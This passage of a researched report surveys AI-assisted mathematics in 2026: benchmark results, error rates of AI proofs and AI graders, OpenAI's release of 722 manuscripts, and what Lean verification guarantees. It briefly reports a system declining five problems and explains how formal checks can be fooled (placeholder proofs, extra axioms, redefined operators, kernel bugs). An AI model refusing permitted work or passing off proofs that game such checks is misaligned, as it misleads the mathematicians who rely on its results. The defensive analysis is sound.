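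ProofCouncil, rebuilt around OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, about $5 each, so the two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. Together the two systems solved all ten, ignoring poor citations and writing.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems, fewer than the model solved without it. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Humanize's model as Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The reviewers found it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

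OpenAI's model had gone from five problems to seven while its cost fell by two-thirds. Each round used a different set of ten problems, so a gain of two could be luck, but the fall in cost is not. First Proof says ProofCouncil also gained two. The June verdicts give it six passes, so the organisers have apparently credited it with the problem it lost to the server error. The next round is due in January 2027.

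### Problems that nobody has solved

Every First Proof problem has a short proof that some mathematician found within hours or months. Success rates on open problems are far lower. In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom published results for the 68 Erdős problems that Bloom had picked for Epoch AI's benchmark. Each of five AI systems had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent, and the other four solved none. At $300 a problem, that is about $10,000 for each solution.

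The same model scored 3 per cent in September and 70 per cent in October. Most of Bloom's problems had resisted mathematicians for decades, which probably explains most of the gap. Requiring a formal proof also lowers the score, because a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before formalising it. Adamczewski and Bloom think their figures may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

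Contamination is not a problem for now, because nobody had solved any of the 68 problems by August 2026. Later models may train on published solutions, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes comparing models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended.

Other groups have tried to rely less on one person's taste in problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an agent on all 353 statements from the Erdős collection that volunteers had by then translated into Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent, but those nine settled only four problems beyond dispute. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

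### Seven hundred problems and the cost of reading

The fullest public account of failure is Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which describes running Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open in about the first week of December 2025. The problems were public, so this was not a sealed test, but the team fixed the list beforehand and, on Tao's advice, reported the failures prominently. The models are now a year old, and the success rate has surely risen since.

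Aletheia's built-in checking step marked 212 answers as possibly correct. The team could not settle 12 of them, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5 per cent) were wrong and 63 (31.5 per cent) were technically correct. However, 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, so only 13 (6.5 per cent) correctly answered the question he meant.

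Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to the existing paper in five of these cases and found its own solution in the other three. The remaining five answers looked new, though three settled only part of a problem. Later accounts count four new solutions and nine old ones, which suggests that one of the five has since been reclassified. The team's experts thought that none of the five deserved its own paper, and that only one, on problem 1051, was of even mild wider interest.

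Dividing 13 by 700 does not give a valid success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the 13 mix proofs with literature searches, and that the 700 are simply the problems that carried a label on a website. The numbers are better suited to calculating how many answers people must read to find one that matters.

- One answer to the question Erdős meant: 212 ÷ 13, or about 16.
- One apparently new result: 212 ÷ 5, or about 42.
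- One result of wider interest: all 212.

Without the automatic check, the team would have had to read 700 answers, or up to 140 for each new result. If a first reading takes half an hour, then even with the check, each new result takes 21 hours of reading, nearly all of it spent on answers that don't produce one.

Feng and colleagues reduced the load on specialists by reviewing the solutions in two stages. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas first went through them quickly, at the risk of some mistakes, and cut the number to 27. The specialists then concentrated on those, about five for each new result. The most laborious step came last, when the team checked whether each solution was already in the literature and whether the problem on the website was the one Erdős intended. This step cut the count of new solutions from nine to five without anyone finding an error in the mathematics.

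### AI graders

Aletheia checks its answers with an AI grader, a language model that reads a written proof and returns a verdict. Such graders are attractive because checking by people is slow. First Proof needed thirty specialists for 39 answers. AI graders are also unreliable. In the 700-problem run, Aletheia's grader passed 137 wrong answers and rejected 488 answers. If all 488 were wrong, it passed 22 per cent of the wrong answers, and if some were right, the share is higher. Because correct answers were rare, this error rate was enough to make two-thirds of the answers it passed wrong. Nobody graded the rejected answers, so the number of correct proofs among them is unknown.

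Some AI graders compare only the results and don't check the proof. *Continual Graph Memory* reports that a second language model compared the Ansatz system's results on First Proof's October problems with the published ones, and describes these as "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews". In First Proof's June round, such a comparison would have passed an answer that all three referees rejected. The problem asked whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT correctly concluded that it cannot, but it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The referees warned that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

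Using several graders at once brings other problems. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes proofs and models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge them. In one run the first model wrongly declared a problem solved. The Google and OpenAI graders found real flaws, but the Anthropic grader never delivered a judgement because its connection failed. The software stored the failure as a rejection, so the record shows three identical votes. The same fault would have counted as a vote against a correct proof.

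Measuring how often AI graders are right on research mathematics requires human verdicts for comparison. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referee reports from First Proof's June round to compare a plain prompt with a method that first rewrites each proof in a stricter layout. Because the reports were already online, the researchers had to block their graders from First Proof's website and check which pages the graders visited. They also dropped every answer from one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors, which left fewer than thirty human verdicts.

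## Can people check hundreds of AI-written papers by reading them?

First Proof found specialists to read every answer it received. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all written by a model it had not released. It put them on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, so no journal editor had chosen referees for them. Mathematicians who wanted to know whether a paper was correct had to read it themselves or rely on a machine to check it.

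The papers cover most areas of mathematics. One proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if any two points at distance 1 must have different colours. Another proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute.

### What the figures count

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 preprints on 372 problems. The numbers differ because OpenAI sorted its results into 372 groups, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains, and many groups contain several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science with 73 papers, and 37 in combinatorics with 50. News reports of "more than 350"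 or "nearly 400" results round the number of groups. Some sources give 719 manuscripts, which is the original 722 minus three that OpenAI soon withdrew.

Sources also differ on the share of results with a formal proof in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, says OpenAI had formalised 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent. Leech and colleagues give the same percentage straight after figures about the 372 problems, so a reader could take it for a share of problems. In November a post on Buzzard's Xena blog put the share of papers with Lean code at about 45 per cent. That is a looser count, because a paper's code may leave out its main theorem. OpenAI had also promised to keep adding formal proofs. The company's earlier announcement also gave a figure of 45 per cent, but that was a success rate.

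### What the yield leaves out

OpenAI's yield of 9 per cent, or 372 of about 4,000 problems, includes partial solutions. By the company's own classification, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234 problems, and proved special cases for another 27 per cent. If only full solutions count, the yield is about 6 per cent. Leech and colleagues also note that only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. For nearly all the others, a reader has to follow a general argument.

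*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That average excludes failed attempts. If each of those used as much computing as the average result, OpenAI used about 32 hours per result, nearly eleven times as much. At least one result was also an exception to the usual procedure. In a 199-page proof, the model showed that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues suspect that this proof took far more than three hours.

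The yield also doesn't show how the other 3,600 or so attempts failed. They may have ended without a claimed proof, or with confident wrong proofs that OpenAI then filtered out. The published papers are probably sound if the model rarely writes a wrong proof. If it often does, their quality depends on the filter, and outsiders don't know how many errors the filter misses. Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems shows that a filter can miss many, since most of the answers that passed its automatic check were wrong.

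The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized these gaps the day after the release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the training or the procedure, and that such a report "would never pass peer review". He slightly overstated the point about the failure rate, since OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it tried. His point about procedure is stronger, because OpenAI published its prompts, with summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten of the results.

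### The wrong sign

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign. The mistake was in one of them, and it invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

The two dependent papers were about the Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. The conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians describe the large-scale structure of such a shape with objects called classes. Some classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations, and these classes all pass a certain test. The conjecture is that any class that passes the test is a combination of classes that come from such smaller shapes. The withdrawn papers dealt only with special cases. One of the three manuscripts, for instance,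 was about "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional shapes.

The faulty argument relied on an earlier theorem that applies only when a certain count is zero. The model took one sign in this count to be +1, but the paper's own convention made it −1. As an invented example, 3 − 3s equals 0 when s is +1 and 6 when s is −1. With the correct sign the count was not zero, so the theorem did not apply, and everything that depended on applying it was left unproved.

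Such a mistake is hard to spot by reading. A reader could have checked each later step against the one before and found nothing wrong, because catching the error requires working out the sign again from the convention. The Weil classes manuscript is dated 18 September, so OpenAI had it for eighteen days before publishing it, and withdrew it one day later.

The withdrawal doesn't show that the statements in the three papers are false, just as the gap in Kempe's proof didn't refute the four-colour theorem. The special cases of the Hodge conjecture are therefore open again, as they were before 6 October. If the remaining steps in the two dependent papers are sound, anyone who finds another construction with the required properties can reuse those steps.

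OpenAI records changes to the papers in a history file on GitHub. By 8 October it had revised more than a dozen manuscripts, and two days later Leech and colleagues counted 14 with repairs, in addition to the three withdrawals. They rightly call this normal for research at this level. The 17 repaired or withdrawn papers are 2.4 per cent of the 722, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only papers in which somebody had noticed a mistake after four days, when probably nobody had read most of them carefully.

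Errors can also spread, because some of the manuscripts depend on others. One 62-page paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether a single algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee who checks all 62 pages has therefore checked only part of the proof.

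### Who can read them

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes messages that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, sent him on the night of the release. Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her, found the AI-written paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The model that wrote it cited earlier work without explaining why it could be used despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations were irrelevant. To find out what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

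This paper had a Lean proof, so Aaronson was fairly sure that it was right, but he wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Moshkovitz's complaint about the citations resembles what First Proof's referees found in June, that the answers were thinnest at the hardest step.

Other readers gave up. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the release. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Rejecting a paper for poor writing saves the referees' time, but the proof may still be correct.

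Checking the papers by reading them is difficult mainly because few people are qualified to read any particular one, and they have other work. After the withdrawals, 419 manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result. If each took one specialist a working week, the total would be about nine years of one person's work, which is small for a whole discipline. But a hard paper can take much longer than a week, as the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture found.

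A journal would assign referees to each paper, but readers on GitHub choose what to read, and they start with famous problems. Moshkovitz opened the Unique Games paper within hours. A paper on a minor question may go unread for years, and until someone reads it, its inclusion in the collection is weak evidence that it is correct. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

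### AI as a reader

Mathematicians increasingly ask AI systems to read papers too. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation the author had long doubted. The sample is small and informal, and it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

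MathArena, a group that tests AI systems on mathematics, ran a larger study. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, one of the researchers, summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post most of their preprints, and to look for an explicit counterexample to each. They then verified the counterexamples and sorted the papers by how serious the problems were.

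| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 61% |
| Intent clear, but the literal wording fails | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

Only two papers in the later period had a serious error, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He says it is also possible that more recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments an AI wrote. If so, AI readers are least reliable on papers like OpenAI's.

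The method also misses bad proofs of true theorems, because a search for counterexamples can only expose a false theorem. It would not have caught the error in Kempe's paper, because no map needs five colours. It would miss the wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscript too if the theorem there is true.

An AI reader is therefore more useful when it reports an error than when it reports none. If it reports a counterexample or a wrong sign, a mathematician can usually check that one point quickly, as Castillo-Ramirez did. If it reports no errors, the mathematician must either trust it or read the whole proof. AI readers can reduce the number of bad papers that reach human referees, but someone still needs to confirm that the proofs in the remaining papers are valid.

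### The cap on preprints

Preprint servers were struggling before OpenAI's release. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced on 1 October that arXiv, which covers physics, computer science and other fields as well as mathematics, would limit how often anyone could submit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it.

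Under the new rule, each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. It took effect five days before OpenAI's release, so it wasn't a response to that release, and it doesn't apply to GitHub. At two papers a month, one person would have needed thirty years to post all 722 manuscripts on arXiv.

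telescoper (2026), who writes the blog In the Dark, noticed that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. Large teams can therefore take turns. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the rule, objects that the number of moderators now decides how much science enters the record each month. She accepts that the pressure on them is real, and reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

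Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the cap, which was more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate hardly changed, and one month is too short to show whether the cap has slowed growth. The cap would not prevent a total that large, since 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach it. It also does nothing to ensure that papers are correct, because arXiv's moderators do not referee the papers they accept.

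### Why publish them all?

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published on the day of the release, gives the company's reasons for releasing the results. OpenAI wanted them to advance human knowledge and make further progress possible, and it wanted to be open about how it had obtained them. It had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Aaronson writes that OpenAI published the results on the group's recommendation. OpenAI says more cautiously that it had "drawn on their advice", and that it was still looking for a community-run home for the papers that would meet the group's guidelines.

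The announcement doesn't explain why all the papers had to appear on the same day. OpenAI could have quickly announced which problems it believed it had solved, then released the papers in batches after rewriting them so that specialists could read them. The announcement itself needed to be quick because specialists were still working on these problems. The Unique Games manuscript is dated 23 September, so for about two weeks specialists such as Moshkovitz were working on a problem that OpenAI had reason to think was solved, and a longer delay would have wasted more of their time. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

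The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the work itself, condemning the release in a statement that included the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds this position untenable, because anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, including a company that mathematicians dislike, and because nobody could enforce a ban once such models are widely available. That is a good answer to people who want AI companies to leave open problems alone, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint, which Signal Desk also makes, that OpenAI left the burden of checking to other people. OpenAI has offered to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, but these are meant to help people understand the major results and would not help with the minor ones, which are the least likely to find a reader.

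## What does "checked in Lean" guarantee?

Many of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, so a computer can do much of the checking that mathematicians had no time for. How much this settles depends on what the code contains and how it was checked. People use "checked in Lean" for anything from code that ran once on its author's machine to a proof that several independent programs accepted.

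### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics as well as software. Leonardo de Moura created it and still leads its design. Its mathematics library, Mathlib, contains about 2.5 million lines of definitions and proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Mathlib covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics. Experts review what goes into Mathlib, which matters because a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions it uses.

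Programming languages sort data into types. The number 7 is a whole number and the word "cat" is a piece of text, and many languages refuse to run a program that multiplies one by the other. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5 is a type with no objects. To prove a theorem, someone writes a term, which is an object whose type is the statement. The computer checks the proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. This check is mechanical, even if the term took years to find.

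Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The term `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", proves that a thing equals itself. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, and it defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. Applying the rules turns 2 + 2 into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, which is 4. Both sides are the same number, so `rfl` has the right type. If the 4 were a 5, Lean would report an error.

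Proofs about "if" and "and" work the same way:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

A and B can be any statements, and ∧ means "and". A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of each. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that swaps the two parts of any such pair. The second line defines that function, which takes a pair h and returns its second part followed by its first.

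The terms for serious theorems are far too long to write by hand, so people use tactics, which are commands that build a term step by step:

```
theorem swap_again (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The tactic `intro h` assumes a proof h of "A and B", `constructor` splits the goal into two, B and A, and the last two lines prove each one. Other tactics search for whole proofs. They don't have to be reliable, because Lean's kernel checks the finished term and rejects it if it is wrong. The same applies to a proof from a language model.

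Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which can stand in for a proof of any statement. The line `theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry` produces only a warning. Mathematicians use `sorry` so they can sketch a long proof and fill in the gaps later.

The kernel accepts axioms without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
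- `Quot.sound`: when a definition treats related objects as the same, they become equal. This is how 1/2 and 2/4 can be one fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type is not empty, one may pick an object from it without showing how to find one.

Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, the set theory that most mathematicians take as their foundation. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if ZFC is still free of contradiction after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and this extended ZFC also have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A Lean proof about prime numbers may therefore, in principle, depend on slightly more than ZFC, though few mathematicians would worry about that.

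Mathematicians outside the Lean community took notice when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, said he still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin formalised the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and even simplified it without fully understanding it.

Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it. He adds that for many papers in OpenAI's release, nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

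### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that when n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. It covers all a, b, c and n of the type ℕ, the natural numbers, with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so it includes the case a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that case refutes it. The code still compiles, because a false statement is a legitimate type that happens to be empty. A correct version has to exclude zero:

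```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Nobody can prove Buzzard's version, so the mistake would show up as soon as somebody tried. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the statement may then have a proof, which the kernel will correctly accept.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the equation in the conjecture with a condition that uses this subtraction, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, 3 + 3 was correct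 for only one. The kernels made no error, because the proof was valid for a different statement.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives two simpler examples. Anyone can name any statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the natural numbers or their operations so that a line of code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Mathlib contains statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem that its maintainers have checked, so anyone who claims to have proved either can use those.

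Short Lean statements are not hard to learn to read. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, could check that Lean versions of his own papers were correct. But some statements are long. Buzzard cites a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The conjecture is about which classes of a shape come from smaller shapes inside it, and Mathlib doesn't yet define the map that assigns a class to each smaller shape.

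The classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups do not break down into smaller ones. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 isolated "sporadic" groups. The start-up Axiom announced a formal proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The formal statement of the theorem depends on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its file imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines matter for its meaning, because they define the groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

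In his view, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence that no wrong definition has left a real sporadic group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition that lets too many groups onto the list makes the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof would not expose it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. If somebody proved that Höhn's groups match Tau Ceti's, that would support both sets of definitions. Eleven sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, would still need checking.

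A mismatch can also be easy to spot. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Even when the Lean statement matches the paper's, the written proof may be wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

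### Does the code compile?

To compile a project, Lean reads each file, runs the tactics and passes the finished terms to the kernel. It stops with an error if a tactic fails or a step is missing. Compiling therefore catches unfinished proofs and code that nobody else can run.

Anyone with a laptop can compile a short proof, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13.4 million lines. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, he put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can run other commands as it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company, whose claim he was checking, lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code compiled there. It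 has about five times as many lines as Mathlib but took nearly 20 times as long to compile. Few mathematicians can repeat that test.

A team of AI agents had written the code between 7 and 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. It follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. Buzzard notes that its method works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, but an earlier formal proof had covered the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so there is no gap. Buzzard had already been 99.9 per cent sure of Wiles's theorem, and he thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing about it from the formalisation. He was impressed that AI could translate thousands of pages of published mathematics in eleven days.

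The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is more than three times as long. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors, and few people could claim to have checked all of it. Axiom found mostly small errors in the published work, but also 34 noteworthy deviations that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the formal proof takes a different route, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The formal proof therefore supports the theorem but not every argument in the original articles.

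### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile even if its main theorem is unproved. Lean's editor shows a double blue tick beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted, and the tick appears even if the theorem depends on an earlier lemma whose proof is `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and any use of `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, no step has been skipped in this way.

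An extra assumption can be legitimate. One early formal proof of the unit-distance result assumed two theorems that number theorists had accepted for decades. But each added assumption weakens the claim. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, told users of Lean's chat forum that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust" (Rute, 2025).

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits used an extra axiom to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean allows a proof to run a compiled program and accept its answer as an axiom, which is much faster than calculating inside the kernel. The firm found a case where the compiled program and the kernel disagreed. If one asks for one character starting far beyond the end of a text, Lean's definition gives the empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The two answers imply that the empty text equals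 a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean showed its usual ticks, though the kernel itself was not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) points out that the list of axioms reveals the trick, because it has a fourth entry for the compiled calculation.

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny built seven tiny files, all of which compile, to show which check catches which problem. Sonny used leanchecker, which runs the stored proofs through Lean's own kernel again, and nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, which allowed only the three standard axioms in this test.

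| The file "proves" | Extra entry in the axiom list | leanchecker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4, honestly | None | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5, from an invented axiom | The invented axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with `sorry` | `sorryAx` | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with kernel checking switched off | None | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5, in a number system whose only number is 0 | None | Accepts | Accepts |
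| 2 + 2 = 5, with a redefined plus sign | None | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 is prime, from a faulty definition | None | Accepts | Accepts |

The last three files pass everything because their proofs are valid. Only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the trick.

The comparator, documented in Reservoir's *Comparator*, makes that reading much shorter. A person who doesn't trust the code writes a small file, called the challenge, that contains only the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The untrusted code is called the solution. The comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, where the untrusted code can't interfere, it checks that the solution's theorem has the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It can also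 run nanoda on the same data. A solution that redefines the plus sign fails the first check, because its plus is a different operation from the one in the challenge.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the challenge can be Mathlib's own statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparator matched the proved theorem to that statement and that the proof uses only the standard axioms. Buzzard ran the comparator and got the same result, so nobody has to read the proof's 13.4 million lines to know what it proves. The comparator saves much less work on the classification of finite simple groups, where somebody still has to read thousands of lines of definitions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can confirm that a theorem has a proof, but not that the theorem is the one people had in mind.

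### Is the proof valid?

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove any statement.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

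The bug was in how the kernel handled some type definitions. Lean users define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the number after another natural number. The type being defined can appear inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such nested definitions into a simpler form. If a definition had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter disappeared in the rewriting and the kernel did not check it. Someone could therefore put a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks the parameter before passing the definition to the kernel. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, code that builds definitions and can send them to the kernel directly.

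The comparator would not have helped by itself, because it relies on the same kernel. A second checker should have caught the error, but the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. nanoda did check the forgotten parameter, but a separate bug meant it didn't check a name in a different kind of expression, and the meaningless expression in Kumar's file was of that kind. nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, after someone else reported it, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

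Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the episode undermines the case for independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proofs partly so that other programs can check them, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He also blames Lean's design, in which the kernel handles many things that Isabelle and HOL Light leave to code outside their kernels.

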